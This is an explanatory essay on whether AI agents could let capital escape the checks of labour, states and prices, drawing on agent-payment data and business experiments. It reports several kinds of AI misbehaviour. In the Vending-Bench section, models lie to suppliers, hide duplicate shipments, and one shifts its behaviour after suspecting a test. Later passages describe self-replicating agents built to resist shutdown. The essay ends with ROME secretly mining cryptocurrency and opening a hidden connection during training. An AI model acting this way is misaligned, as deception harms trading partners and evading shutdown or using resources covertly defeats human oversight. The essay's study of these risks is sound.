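# Could AI agents free capital from the checks of labour, states and prices?

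## Capital, its three checks, and what escaping them would mean

Capital is any asset that produces income for whoever controls it, such as a rental building, a fleet of vans, a patent or a block of shares. Its owners have rarely been able to use it as they please, because they need workers to make it productive, governments tax and regulate them, and customers can take their money elsewhere. That may change with AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal over many steps and take actions such as buying, selling or signing up for services. An owner whose agents can do the work of a clerk or a manager needs fewer people, and an agent that earns its own money might not need an owner. Economists, lawyers and AI researchers disagree about how far either change could go and who would gain.

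A company that delivers parcels in one city can illustrate the question. At first it has two owners, a manager, a few dispatchers, forty couriers, its own vans and a rented depot. Later the owners hand dispatching, pricing and bookkeeping to AI agents, which also sign up customers and recruit couriers. Later still, driverless vans and robots deliver the parcels, and nobody works at the company.

### Capital, agents and principals

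The Conversation's *Piketty has redefined capital, after 200 years of confusion* defines capital in the everyday business sense, which the economist Thomas Piketty also adopted, as a saleable asset that can bring a monetary return. The company's vans qualify, as do cash, shares, buildings, machinery and intellectual property. Economists since Adam Smith have mostly meant the physical things used in production, and many now call skills "human capital". But the company's couriers are not capital in the business sense, because nobody can sell them or pledge them to a bank. Only slavery turned people into this kind of capital. Piketty estimates that the enslaved population of the United States had a market value of about 150% of a year's national income, until emancipation in 1863 reduced it to zero.

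An AI agent is capital, like the vans. It does work that the company once paid a dispatcher to do, but it is software that someone owns. The money that used to go to the dispatcher as wages now goes to the company's owners, or to the AI developer that rents them the agent.

Ownership, in turn, depends on the state. The legal scholar Katharina Pistor argues in *Empire of Law* that capital has two ingredients, an asset and the legal code that protects it. Property, contract and bankruptcy law settle whose claim comes first when several people want the same van, and how long that claim lasts. States back those rules with force, so an owner who escaped every state would also lose secure title to the vans. But Pistor points out that owners can choose among states. They can incorporate in one country and write their contracts under the law of another, as long as at least one state is willing to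 enforce the result.

Definitions of an AI agent vary. In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) documented 30 widely used products, each of which had to work with little supervision, break a high-level goal (their example is "make money") into steps, act on the outside world through software tools, and cope with vague instructions and new tasks. A system passed the test for complex goals if it used a tool three times without help on a task the user had described only in general terms, and it could still rely on a human for critical decisions. A product can therefore count as an agent without being close to able to run a delivery company. Nearly all of the 30 ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so an owner who rents agents depends on a few suppliers.

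In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a more ambitious kind of system. Their example is an agent that is given $100,000 and told to make $1 million on a retail website within a few months. The agent then forms its own plan and makes the necessary transactions.

The principal is the person or organisation that an agent acts for and that answers for the agent. Both words come from law. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a summary of American legal rules, defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree that one will act on the other's behalf and under the other's control. Software is not a person in law, so an AI agent is an agent only by analogy, and the analogy is weakest on control. Hadfield and Koh compare an AI system's goals to an incomplete contract, because no designer can spell out what the system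 should do in every case, so nobody can be sure what it is optimising. For example, an owner who tells an agent to raise the delivery company's profits has not said whether it may cut the couriers' sick pay. Researchers call an agent misaligned when it pursues something other than what its principal wants.

### The three checks

A check is anything that makes those who control capital take account of other people's interests. The delivery company's workers are a check on it as long as it employs people. The couriers can strike, quit, or refuse an order to drive a van with bad brakes. Parcels then pile up while the rent falls due, so the owners have to bargain.

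The state is another check. It can tax the company's profits, limit drivers' hours and sue the company. As a last resort, it can dissolve the company, because firms are, as Hadfield and Koh put it, "fictional entities created by corporate law".

Prices are the third check. If a rival delivers for less, or customers tire of late parcels, income falls below costs and the company goes bankrupt, even if no one intends it. Prices also carry information about what people want and what things cost to provide, a role the economist Friedrich Hayek emphasised.

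Each of these checks has a deliberate part and a part that works only because companies and governments need people. The distinction comes from *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025), which argues that people could lose influence step by step as institutions stop needing them. The deliberate part is easy to see when couriers strike, residents vote for a council that promises safer roads, or customers organise a boycott. The other part operates without anyone deciding to use it. The company pays enough to keep its couriers even when none has threatened to leave. A government that lives on the taxes of working people has a reason to keep them healthy and educated, whoever wins the election, and the officials and police who carry out its orders can refuse. Sellers provide what households want because households have money, which they earn mostly by working. Kulveit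 and colleagues put consumer spending at around 70% of American GDP, and labour's share at around 60% for over a century. They add that the other part is hard to appreciate because nobody has ever seen an economy without it.

Much of the deliberate part depends on the unplanned part. Couriers can choose to strike, but the strike hurts the company only because it needs couriers. In *Extreme power concentration*, written for the careers charity 80,000 Hours, Hadshar concludes that under full automation people could still strike, but the strike would have no force because they would have no valuable labour to withhold. A boycott likewise matters only while the boycotters have money to spend.

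A ballot counts the same whether or not the voter has a job. Kulveit and colleagues argue that democratic control would still weaken, since states extended and respected political rights partly because they depended on citizens as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. Pensioners are a reason to doubt the simplest version of this claim about what motivates governments, since most no longer work and politicians still seek their votes. But pensioners' countries depend on other people's work, and no country has yet held an election in which almost no voters worked.

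### A company that slipped its checks

The checks have never been complete, and owners got around them long before software existed. In 1602 the States General, the governing assembly of the Dutch Republic, chartered the Dutch East India Company. The Nationaal Archief's *Introduction to the Archives of the Verenigde Oostindische Compagnie* says that several smaller companies had been competing so fiercely for Asian trade that their returns dwindled, and that the government, at war with the king of Spain and Portugal, pressed them to merge into a single company it could use in the war.

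The Dutch East India Company's charter gave it generous terms (Reynders, 2009, *A Translation of the Charter of the Dutch East India Company*). For 21 years, nobody else was allowed to sail from the Netherlands to the lands east of the Cape of Good Hope. In that territory, the Company could sign treaties in the name of the States General, build forts, keep troops, and appoint governors and judges. *The Rise of the Company-State* describes the outcome as a hybrid of company and state.

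Those powers loosened all three checks. According to World History Commons, an online collection of historical sources, the Company's treaties obliged Asian rulers to hand over nutmeg and cloves at a fixed price, and it could use force to defend its rights to a crop. It destroyed clove trees on several islands to concentrate the harvest on one. When it took the Banda Islands for their nutmeg, its forces killed, starved or drove out almost the entire population. The charter also let Company officers seize sailors who had signed on and bring them aboard, after speaking to the city authorities, which made quitting difficult. Even shareholders had little recourse when the directors kept the money that the charter had promised to return after ten years, because the States General sided with the directors.

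Still, the state had only lent the Company its public powers. The Company's governors swore loyalty to the States General as well as to the Company, and the assembly had to approve their appointments. The state, in turn, needed the Company's consent to use its ships or cannon. Prices eventually became a check on the Company again too. When war with Britain broke out in 1780, the return fleets stopped sailing home, the Company had little to auction, and its credit collapsed. The new Dutch government nationalised it in 1796 and revoked its charter on 1 January 1800.

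So owners can partly escape these checks for nearly two centuries if a state finds them useful, and the people harmed most may be those with no voice in that state. But the Company always needed workers, and about 970,000 people sailed from Europe on its ships. It could bully its sailors but could not operate without them, and AI agents might remove that dependence.

### Escape by owners and escape by agents

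If the delivery company does escape its checks, it matters a great deal who ends up free. It could be the two owners, with the couriers gone, the city dependent on the company's taxes, and the agents doing exactly what the owners tell them. Or the agents could stop answering to the owners too, and the company's money would go wherever the agents direct it.

Hadshar writes about owners escaping these checks. Large projects have always needed many workers, so their leaders have had to make some effort to persuade those workers that the project was acceptable. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak, and Amazon needs about 1.5 million. A small group with enough AI workers could do without that persuasion. Hadshar treats a takeover by AI systems themselves as a separate problem. Kulveit and colleagues think the debate has focused too much on small groups of humans. They think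 a great deal of power could pass to the AI systems, because AI work may become too fast, large and complex for people to oversee, and some systems might in effect own themselves.

Evidence for one kind of escape, by owners or by agents, does not support the other and sometimes counts against it. If agents reliably follow their principal's instructions while running a business, escape by owners becomes more plausible and escape by agents less so. Agents that ignore instructions pose a different problem, though Hadshar counts misalignment among the reasons power might stay spread out, because people who hoped to seize it would hesitate to rely on systems that could turn on them. A fall in the labour share (the part of national income paid to people for their work) would show that money had moved away from workers, but not who directs the machines. Disobedience also falls well short of escape,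 since an agent that overspends its budget may still have no money, servers or legal standing of its own.

The two dangers share causes. For example, replacing the couriers removes their leverage over whoever runs the company, whether that is a person or an AI. One danger could also lead to the other. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms that insist on close human oversight to lose business to firms that let their AI systems decide. If that happens, owners might give up control bit by bit, each time for a sound commercial reason.

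### Tools, ownerless agents and a fully automated economy

Arguments on this subject often conflate conditions that need separate treatment. In the most familiar one, agents are a firm's tools. The delivery company's owners keep their shares, the agents act for them, and the dispatchers lose their bargaining power with that employer. The dispatchers' wider position changes much less, because they can look for work elsewhere, and they still pay tax and buy goods that need delivering. If rival companies use the same agents, competition may force them all to pass the savings on to customers, leaving the owners no richer.

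An agent might instead have no owner. Hadfield and Koh describe two ways the law could hold agents to account. It could require a registered human or organisation behind every agent that makes a contract, or it could grant agents legal personhood, the status that lets an entity own property, make contracts, and sue and be sued in its own name. An agent with that status would need assets that a court could seize. Personhood alone would not make an agent ownerless, since the delivery company is already a legal person and has two owners. An agent could also lack an owner in practice without any legal status, if its operator lost interest and it went on paying for its own servers. The tax office would be unsure how to treat one such business in a city of ordinary employers, but the business would still need customers, and perhaps couriers.

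No country is close to having an economy in which AI does nearly all the work. In such an economy, the former dispatchers would have no other employer to go to. Households would have few wages to spend and governments would have few to tax, so the unplanned parts of all three checks would weaken together. Kulveit and colleagues allow that people might still live well, through shares, public payments or a basic income, while losing their say over what the economy produces. Automation on this scale would also leave open who owns the machines. They could belong to pension funds on behalf of millions of people or to a few founders, and some could have no owner.

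An agent that runs a shop at a profit is evidence of what AI tools can do. Extending that result to the whole economy requires further assumptions, mainly that agents can also do physical and unpredictable work more cheaply than people, and that no new jobs appear for the people they replace.

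## What AI agents can do as traders and business operators

Agents have run real shops since 2025, some at a profit and some at a loss. They can find suppliers, negotiate prices, pay bills and keep accounts with little help. People still own the businesses, move the goods and step in when something goes wrong.

### One purchase, step by step

Suppose the delivery company's owners want an agent to keep the vans supplied with brake pads. They first give it that goal, a monthly budget and access to an account, which has to belong to the company or its owners. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) explains that an AI system cannot own property or take on obligations under US law. Courts cannot make software pay damages either, so some person or firm has to answer for what the agent does with the money.

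The agent then searches the web for wholesalers, e-mails several of them and compares their quotes. It may ask for a discount on a larger order, or tell one supplier what another is charging. Once it has agreed terms, it pays. Some digital wallets hold the payment until a person approves it, which is sensible for a large order such as a pallet of brake pads. CryptoSlate's *Tiny x402 payments expose the approval gap holding AI agents back* points out that for very small purchases, the approval can cost more than the payment. When the pads arrive, a mechanic has to unload and fit them. The agent checks the delivery against the order, records the cost and sets a reminder to reorder.

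Luna, an AI agent, manages a shop in San Francisco. A post under its name, *On Running a Real Business*, lists decisions that no human approved beforehand, including ordering tinned seafood and greeting cards and changing the staff schedule. When a checkout tool broke, Luna had to ask its human board for help.

### How agents pay

An agent can use an ordinary payment card, as Luna does. *Agentic payments from the ground up*, a study that Visa funded and produced with the data firm Artemis, separates such purchases from payments between programs. When an agent books a flight for someone, the amount is large enough for a card, and the main difficulty is proving that the customer agreed to the purchase. Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) lets merchants verify this. ACP, a separate standard from OpenAI and Stripe, lets people buy from a merchant without leaving a chat.

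Cards work poorly for tiny payments because a fixed fee can exceed the price of the purchase. Programs that pay each other therefore mostly use stablecoins, digital tokens designed to hold a steady value, usually one dollar. The best-known standard for these payments is x402, developed by Coinbase and Cloudflare. It is named after "402 Payment Required", a code that the web's engineers reserved in 1997 for a payment system that was never introduced.

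*Who's Actually Paying?* (Hodge, 2026) describes how an x402 payment works. Say the delivery company's agent needs a traffic report. It requests the report from a server, which replies with the code 402 and a price. The agent repeats the request with a signed authorisation to pay. An intermediary called a facilitator checks the signature, records the payment on a blockchain (a public ledger that many computers share) and covers the network fee. Nobody reviews the purchase. A newer standard called MPP, from Stripe and the payments company Tempo, does a similar job and can also settle in ordinary money.

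None of these standards settles who pays for a mistake. The Visa study notes that if a malicious message tricks an agent into spending its budget on junk, the loss might fall on the user, the platform, the model's developer or the merchant. The rules for reversing a card payment are also written for one clear order, which is hard to identify when agents pay other agents thousands of times an hour.

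### How much agents actually buy

Estimates of what agents spend through x402 range from a few thousand dollars a month to billions, depending on what counts as an agent's purchase. The largest comes from Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026), which examined every payment of the relevant type on five blockchains in August 2026. But 88% of that money passed through one contract that people use to move funds between blockchains.

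The number of payments is just as misleading. One wallet paid the same address 13.2 million times in 52 days, for less than a cent each. Another 5.7 million payments of exactly one cent, totalling about $57,000, circulated between a few hundred buyers and a few dozen sellers. Excluding these two groups of payments, Bitquery found about 2.2 million agent-like payments a month. On Base, the busiest of the five blockchains, the median seller received $2.50 in August.

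The standard's own website reported much less than Bitquery's headline figure. Its counter showed $24.24 million for the 30 days to 25 August, according to Stablecoin Insider's *AI agents for stablecoins in 2026*. The same article cites a McKinsey estimate that real stablecoin payments of all kinds total $390 billion a year. Even unfiltered, the x402 figure is under 0.1% of that total at an annual rate. Noah Levine, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, counted only $1.6 million for a recent 30-day period after removing wash trades, in which the same party is on both sides. He was responding to an earlier claim of $24 million, according to Blockport's *AI Agent Payments Far Smaller Than Reported; Rails Gain Momentum*.

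Hodge, who works for the blockchain analysis firm TRM Labs, tried to separate agents from other software. Hodge started with the $52.7 million that known facilitators had settled since May 2025, then removed addresses that paid themselves, bulk flows from one or two payers, and sellers with fewer than ten buyers. That left $25.6 million. A loose test counted any payer that made varied payments averaging under a dollar as an agent. A strict test also required months of activity, plus either an entry in a public register of agents or purchases from more than one seller. Agents accounted for 7.5% of the remaining money under the loose test and 0.6% under the strict one. Hodge estimates that agents spend roughly $5,000 to $11,000 a month, which fits the strict test.

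That figure could be too low, as Hodge acknowledges, because an agent that repeatedly buys the same service looks like a simple script. Blockchain counts also omit agents' card purchases, which look much like any other online purchase. Still, there is little public evidence of a large economy of machines trading with each other. After removing wash and test traffic, the Visa study counted $15 million through x402 in the standard's first year and about $25,000 through MPP in its first few weeks.

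### Project Vend

The longest-running public test of an agent in business began with a shop selling from a small fridge. In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the AI developer and the evaluation company Andon Labs had the model Claude Sonnet 3.7 run the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, take notes, talk to customers through the office messaging system and set prices. Willison's *Project Vend* quotes its instructions, which told it to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

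Claudius lost money. It sold goods below cost and told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Employees persuaded it to sell tungsten cubes for a fraction of their price. On 1 April it insisted that it could deliver products in person while wearing a blazer, and it sent alarmed messages to the company's security staff.

In the second phase, newer models took over, and Anthropic added machines in New York and London. Claudius got customer records, better information about its stock, and a second agent as its chief executive. Weeks with a negative profit margin became rare. IntuitionLabs' *Andon Labs' Project Vend* (2026) points out that the models, instructions, tools and roles changed together, so nobody can tell which change turned the losses into profits. The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence* reports that customers could still manipulate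 the agent and that it still ran into legal trouble. When the *Wall Street Journal* tried a similar machine, its reporters persuaded the agent to give away the entire stock.

In June 2026, Andon Labs' co-founder Lukas Petersson told Fortune (2026) that the Anthropic machine had become a little boring, and said, "I don't actually think humans can do much better." Petersson's company builds such agents, and the machine is a fridge in an office, where customers can't easily shop elsewhere without leaving the building. Its record is good evidence that an agent can manage stock and prices for a year, but weaker evidence that one could compete on a high street.

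### A simulated year of trading

Andon Labs also runs *Vending-Bench 2*, a simulation that puts different models through the same business year. Each agent gets $500 and a vending machine in San Francisco, and has to end the year with as much money as possible. It finds suppliers on the internet, orders by e-mail, and moves goods from storage to the machine. Some suppliers overcharge or switch the goods, others go out of business, and customers demand refunds. The run ends early if the agent fails to pay the machine's $2 daily fee for more than ten days in a row. One run takes 3,000 to 6,000 messages.

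Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026) gives these average final balances, as of 24 September 2026:

| Model | Developer | Balance after one simulated year |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | $15,515 |
| GPT-6 Sol | OpenAI | $14,428 |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | $11,182 |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | $10,537 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | $9,235 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | Anthropic | $5,422 |

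Fees for running the agent through the simulated year ranged from $104 for GPT-6 Sol to $810 for GPT-6 Astra. Progress has been quick. Grok 4.3, an earlier model in the same family as Grok 4.7, finished with $35. But according to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, Andon Labs estimates that a strong human strategy would make about $63,000, roughly four times the best score in the table. This is somewhat at odds with Petersson's remark about the office machine, although the $63,000 is an estimate and the simulator is deliberately harsher than an office full of colleagues.

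Some of the agents made their money dishonestly. Andon Labs counted a false statement as a lie only if the model could see the true figure at the time, or if its reasoning showed that it had made the number up on purpose. In one run, Opus 5.5 understated its previous distributor's prices by about a fifth to a new supplier and said the distributor had charged those amounts "for months", when it had used that distributor for about three weeks. GPT-6 Sol kept goods it hadn't been charged for, and Grok 4.7 wrote in its notes a policy of hiding duplicate shipments.

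These agents did roughly what they were asked, since their instructions said that only the final bank balance would count. So the lies are better evidence that owners could use agents for work an employee might refuse than that agents escape their owners' control. A human buyer at the delivery company who refused to deceive a supplier would be a small check on its owners. But agents can also refuse. In a competitive version of the test, Opus 5.5 considered fixing prices with rivals about thirty times and rejected it every time. GPT-6 Astra earned the most and never lied, so an agent could do well in the simulator without cheating.

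In the newest result, Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, came only twelfth. According to 新智元's *AI开售货机一年 Claude猜考场排第12* (2026), a Chinese report on Andon Labs' findings, the model suspected that it was in a test and remembered details from the paper describing the benchmark. When a supplier collapsed, it assumed a trap, and it treated customers' complaints as part of the test. It also bargained weakly and placed orders too small to qualify for wholesale prices. The low score may therefore reflect suspicion more than a lack of business sense. But a model that remembers how the simulator sets demand could also do better there than in a real shop.

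Even without that problem, a simulation can answer only some questions. Researchers can repeat the same year under the same conditions, compare models fairly, and read the reasoning behind a model's lie, which a real supplier could not do. But customer demand is calculated from only the price, season, weather and day of the week, so it cannot fall because customers tire of the products or prefer a nicer shop next door. Cheated suppliers also cannot sue.

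### Luna's shop

Andon Labs set a much harder test in April 2026, when it opened a shop called Andon Market in an expensive part of San Francisco. Its founders signed a three-year lease and gave Luna, an AI agent that runs on Claude models, a budget of $100,000, a company credit card and internet access. According to Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store*, Luna controlled the stock, prices, opening hours and supplier contracts, and chose two people to work the till. It stocked board games, tote bags and books about AI. Bloomberg's *An AI Agent Takes Over a Store and Orders Too Many Candles* (2026) reports that it also ordered too many candles.

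The shop was losing money by September. Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026) quotes a reporter from the local news site SFGate who found no other customers on a sunny weekday afternoon. Luna's balance had fallen by $40,000 to $60,000. Some of that money paid for stock, so not all of it was a trading loss, but sales were well below even the cost of running the AI model. To buy a drink, the reporter had to order it from Luna by telephone, and Luna misheard the brand name "Olipop" as "lollipop".

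Luna's mistakes often involved the physical shop or its own earlier decisions. It repeatedly mistook an electrical cover on the floor for a loose coaster and asked a clerk, Felix Carson, to remove it. A scheduling mix-up left the shop short-staffed on its opening weekend. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that in August Luna recommended dismissing a worker who had arrived late for 17 of 23 shifts, after it had forgotten the attendance policy it had written. *AI Boss Fires Human Worker For First Time At San Francisco Store* (Pandey, 2026) reports that humans reviewed the decision and carried it out. Andon Labs legally employs the staff.

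Accounts differ on how much of the store Luna runs. According to Luna's post, most of its decisions happen without human input, but the SFGate reporter wrote that people still had to "rubber stamp" them. Carson told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that it was almost as if Carson ran the store and the AI had a checklist, but also called Luna a "decent manager" that was flexible about time off. Both accounts of Luna's decisions can be true, since Luna could order greeting cards unaided and still depend on people for anything with legal consequences.

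Andon Market sold gifts that few people needed, in a district with high rents, and a human owner might have failed there too. One shop's losses don't establish what agents in general can do, but they suggest that good results in a simulator carry over poorly to a business where someone has to guess what strangers want. Another of the company's agents, Mona, made 44,000 Swedish kronor in sales and accepted a loss on one event for exposure, according to Distill Intelligence, which gives no profit figure.

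### Trade among agents with no economic instructions

In all these tests, someone told the agent to run a business. In *AI Agent Economics*, Zhang and Shang (2026) asked whether agents would start trading with each other without being told to. They built 24 small simulated worlds, each with six identical agents based on GPT or DeepSeek models. Each agent began with 38 units of "energy", lost 3 units a day plus 0.08 each time it called the model, and dropped out at zero. The agents could earn energy by solving cybersecurity puzzles, but only three were available each day, worth 14, 22 and 34 units. They could also send messages, hold elections and give each other energy. The instructions contained no economic strategy.

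In a comparison world without puzzles, agents sent 83 messages and chose leaders but never gave each other anything. In the 12 worlds of the main experiment, which had puzzles, agents made 86 transfers. Of these, 34 went to agents too poor to survive the next daily charge, and 32 of those gave the recipient enough to survive it. Some agents lent energy and got it back. Others traded votes for access to the puzzles. One agent promised another a puzzle in return for its support, won the election, gave the work to others, and later admitted, "I made you a promise and I broke it".

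The main experiment tested the effects of controlling who gets work. In half of the 12 worlds, the election winner decided who got the puzzles, while in the other half the winner held the same title but the system assigned the puzzles at random. Zhang and Shang measured inequality by averaging two Gini coefficients, one for access to work and one for energy. A Gini coefficient is 0 when everyone has the same amount and approaches 1 when one party has nearly everything. Inequality was 0.085 higher where the winner had real control (p = 0.025), mostly because energy became more unequal. Those leaders gave themselves more of the work, but there were also fewer days when nobody got any, and the longest time any agent went without work was shorter.

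Zhang and Shang then changed four worlds so that running out of energy no longer mattered. Transfers fell from 41 in the matching worlds to 1, and the rescues ended. The agents still competed for office and for the puzzles, and they made 36 promises of access to work.

These results are early evidence that trade, credit and patronage can appear among agents without anyone asking for them. They don't show agents inventing an economy from nothing, because language models learn from human writing full of loans, bribes and broken campaign promises, and the researchers supplied the currency, elections and enforcement. Power also came entirely from the rules the system enforced, so an elected agent without control over the puzzles had a title but no power. This closely parallels Pistor's argument that capital depends on a legal code.

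The agents also earned little. Across the 12 main worlds they solved 62 puzzles and earned 944 units, while the daily charge alone would have come to about 2,370 over the days they were active. Their economy ran mostly on the energy the researchers had given them at the start.

### From running a shop to holding economic power

Labour, the state and prices all still constrain Luna at Andon Market, so it has little economic power, meaning the ability to make other people accept its terms. Carson sometimes ignores its instructions in order to watch the sales floor. The city requires permits, which Luna struggled to obtain. Passers-by don't have to buy anything, and the store is running out of money because too few of them do.

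Better models may well fix Luna's scheduling errors and its mistakes with candles. Luna would then be a competent shopkeeper, but competence has rarely freed shopkeepers from the checks of labour, states and prices. Even the Dutch East India Company owed its power more to its charter than to its skill at trading.

Larger firms also need many kinds of work that running a vending machine does not involve. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from the work of the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. That standard is high, and models could meet it soon, but a company without staff would need models that meet it in many jobs at once.

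Copying agents is a more plausible way to get from small shops to real power. If an agent runs one shop well, its owner can start a thousand copies to run a thousand shops, which no human manager could do alone. Andon Labs took a step in that direction in September 2026, when it opened a waiting list for Pion, a platform that gives agents e-mail, telephone, banking and a web browser so that they can run other people's companies. An owner with a thousand shops would still need leases, stock and clerks, but could do without human managers. Any profits would belong to the owner, who could also replace the agents or close their accounts. An agent could build up its own wealth only if it kept what it earned and paid its own bills.

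## Agents that pay their own running costs

Andon Labs pays Luna's bills, so Luna would stop running if Andon Labs stopped paying. An agent that earned enough to cover its own running costs would not depend on an owner in this way. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (*Self-Sovereign Agent*, 2026) call such a system a self-sovereign agent and argue that one could appear soon. In the best-documented attempt so far, six agents earned almost nothing, and their creators had to give them an allowance.

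### What makes an agent self-sovereign

Qu and colleagues define a self-sovereign agent as one that works without a person watching over it and earns enough to keep itself running. It can move to another computer or copy itself, which makes it hard for any one company to shut down, and it changes its methods when prices, rules or customers change. They assume that a developer sets the agent's goal, such as steady revenue or long-term survival, and that the agent only works out how to reach it.

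They describe four levels of independence. The delivery company's purchasing agent is at the lowest level, because it stops when the company closes its account. One level up, an agent has its own money and breaks even, but it runs on a single rented server, and the server's owner can shut the agent down however much money it has. At the next level, an agent pays for copies of itself on other servers, so a shutdown ends only one copy. The group survives as long as new copies start faster than companies remove old ones. At the highest level, the agents also rewrite their own tools and code as conditions change.

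Most of what an agent needs to pay its own running costs already exists. A program can hold the secret key to a cryptocurrency wallet, which gives it control of the money inside, and some AI and cloud services accept payment from such wallets. Earning money reliably is harder. Qu and colleagues cite the Remote Labor Index, a 2025 test in which the best agent succeeded on only 2.5% of realistic freelance projects. Models have improved a great deal since then, but small mistakes still build up over weeks of work, and an agent that edits its own instructions can break something that used to work. Qu and colleagues also complain that too few tests subtract an agent's running costs from its earnings.

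The AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional suggests that today's best models may already have all the abilities on Qu and colleagues' list. Even if they do, an agent still needs enough income to cover its running costs.

### How long the money lasts

An agent's running costs include computing power (usually rented), outside tools, transaction fees and failed attempts. Call its monthly costs C, its monthly income R and its savings S. If R is below C, the agent lasts S / (C − R) months. If R is above C, its savings grow. It can keep funding copies only from that surplus, because paying for a copy out of savings just divides the same money between two agents.

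Suppose one of the delivery company's owners sets up an agent that plans delivery routes for local shops and keeps the fees in its own wallet. The figures in this example are invented. The agent has $1,200 in savings, costs $500 a month to run and sells 400 route plans a month. Making a copy of it costs $800, including the copy's starting funds.

| Price of a route plan | Monthly income | Monthly gain or loss | Result |
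|---|---|---|---|
| $1.75 | $700 | +$200 | Can fund a copy every four months |
| $1.25 | $500 | $0 | Savings stay at $1,200, with nothing for copies |
| $1.10 | $440 | −$60 | Savings run out after 20 months |
| $0.75 | $300 | −$200 | Savings run out after 6 months |

If an agent makes a surplus at $1.75 a sale, anyone can set up a similar one and charge $1.70. Rivals have a reason to keep entering until the price approaches $1.25, where nobody makes a surplus. The price can fall further if some rivals have cheaper compute or owners willing to lose money for a while. Copies of the agent also compete with each other. If two copies split the same 400 monthly sales at $1.75, each takes in $350. If each still costs $500 a month to run, each loses $150 a month.

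Pearson, in *Capitalizing Untethered AI Agents*, adds that competition will also raise agents' costs, because they all need compute and will bid up its price. Hyperdimensional expects competition in online gig work too, with agents bidding pay down to a subsistence level.

Even at $1.75, a few unlucky months could bankrupt the agent before its surplus builds up. If its monthly net income averages $200 with a standard deviation of about $600, its chance of eventually going broke is, by a common approximation, e^(−2 × 200 × 1,200 / 600²), or about 26%. This assumes it never spends anything on copies, which would reduce its reserves.

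Qu and colleagues accept that breaking even is difficult, but reply that an agent needs only one profitable niche, and perhaps only some of the time. It could shut down most of its activity between jobs to lower C. They also point to falling costs. The developer MiniMax says that its M2.5 model can run for about a dollar an hour, or roughly $720 for a month of continuous running. Another developer reported that an agent had published more than 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, a rate that would bring in slightly more than $720 a month. These are two different systems, and one good week may not last, but on these figures breaking even is not absurdly far off. However, cheaper compute would help the agent's rivals just as much.

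### Six agents with $600 each

Enterprise DNA's *The abandoned agent that's still alive and self-employed, five months later* retells a widely shared story about an agent that paid its own running costs. In its version, a Japanese team gave six agents $600 each and left them to run on their own. Five ran out of money, and one, called Sami, supported itself as a freelancer. Enterprise DNA took the story from a single thread on X and advised caution.

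The team's own paper, *OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026), instead reports that none of the six agents earned enough to keep going. On 9 May, about six weeks after the first agent started, the team put them on an allowance of $15 a day, and they still depended on it in mid-June, when the account ends. Sami's one success was a book of its essays, which a stranger bought for $5, enough to keep it running for eight hours.

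The agents were fairly free to choose what they did. In *$600 to Live*, sami (2026) reports that their instructions were to "Live freely" and that the money was meant to last thirty days. In late April the team also removed a default instruction that told the agents not to pursue self-preservation, replication or resources. The agents then did much more on their own initiative, but they did not start making money. The team made other changes at about the same time, which may have affected the agents' behaviour.

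Sami's blog puts its earnings higher, at $50 from an early project, but its accounts don't add up. The samiopenlife post *What $15 a Day Buys You* put Sami's costs at $870 by day 58, and a later post, *The Paper Got Rejected. Here Is What It Cost*, put them at about $2,370 by day 75. The $600 and the daily allowance together come to only about $1,000 by day 75, so either the team had put in more money or the agent's bookkeeping was wrong. On either cost figure, Sami's income covered less than 6% of its costs.

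Part of the trouble was that websites are built for human users. Masumori and colleagues describe phone checks, unstable logins and CAPTCHAs (puzzles meant to keep programs out), and Sami's blog lists platforms that banned or suspended the agent. The researchers opened accounts and repaired failures for the agents, so an agent left on its own would have had an even harder time. They also found that a model that does well on an assigned task is much worse at finding work that would cover its running costs.

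Newer models have since overtaken the ones the six ran on, but they have also struggled to find customers. In a test that Andon Labs published in December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon each started five real online businesses, with $1,000 for each business and no human help. *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* (Faisal, 2026) reports that all 15 lost money. Astra's businesses lost the least, an average of $89 each, but they sold nothing. At that rate, $1,000 would last about five weeks. Few human businesses make a profit in their first three days either, so a run of several months would be a much better test.

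### Automaton and ROME

Automaton is an open-source project by the programmer Sigil Wen that tries to build self-supporting agents. Conway, the organisation behind it, defines an automaton as an agent that runs continuously, improves and copies itself, and needs no human operator. It adds, "If it cannot pay, it stops existing." COAI Research's *Position* links the project to the risk of gradual disempowerment.

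TBPN's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026) reports that thousands of these agents were already running in February 2026, and that some used up $1,000 of server credit within minutes while they looked for income on prediction markets and in software sales. There is no good public evidence that any of them covers its costs. They also rely on Conway's cloud servers, so an agent that did break even would still be renting its servers from its maker.

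According to *Let It Flow* (2025), a paper from a research team linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the team's AI model ROME mined cryptocurrency during training, although nobody had asked it to make money. The model was learning to use software tools by reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and error with rewards, when Alibaba Cloud's firewall flagged suspicious traffic from the training servers. The researchers first suspected a configuration mistake or an outside attacker, but then found that the times of the alerts matched the agent's own actions in the model's logs. The agent had diverted some of the graphics processors to mining, which means doing calculations for a blockchain in return for coins. It had also opened a hidden connection to an outside computer, and neither action was useful for its tasks.

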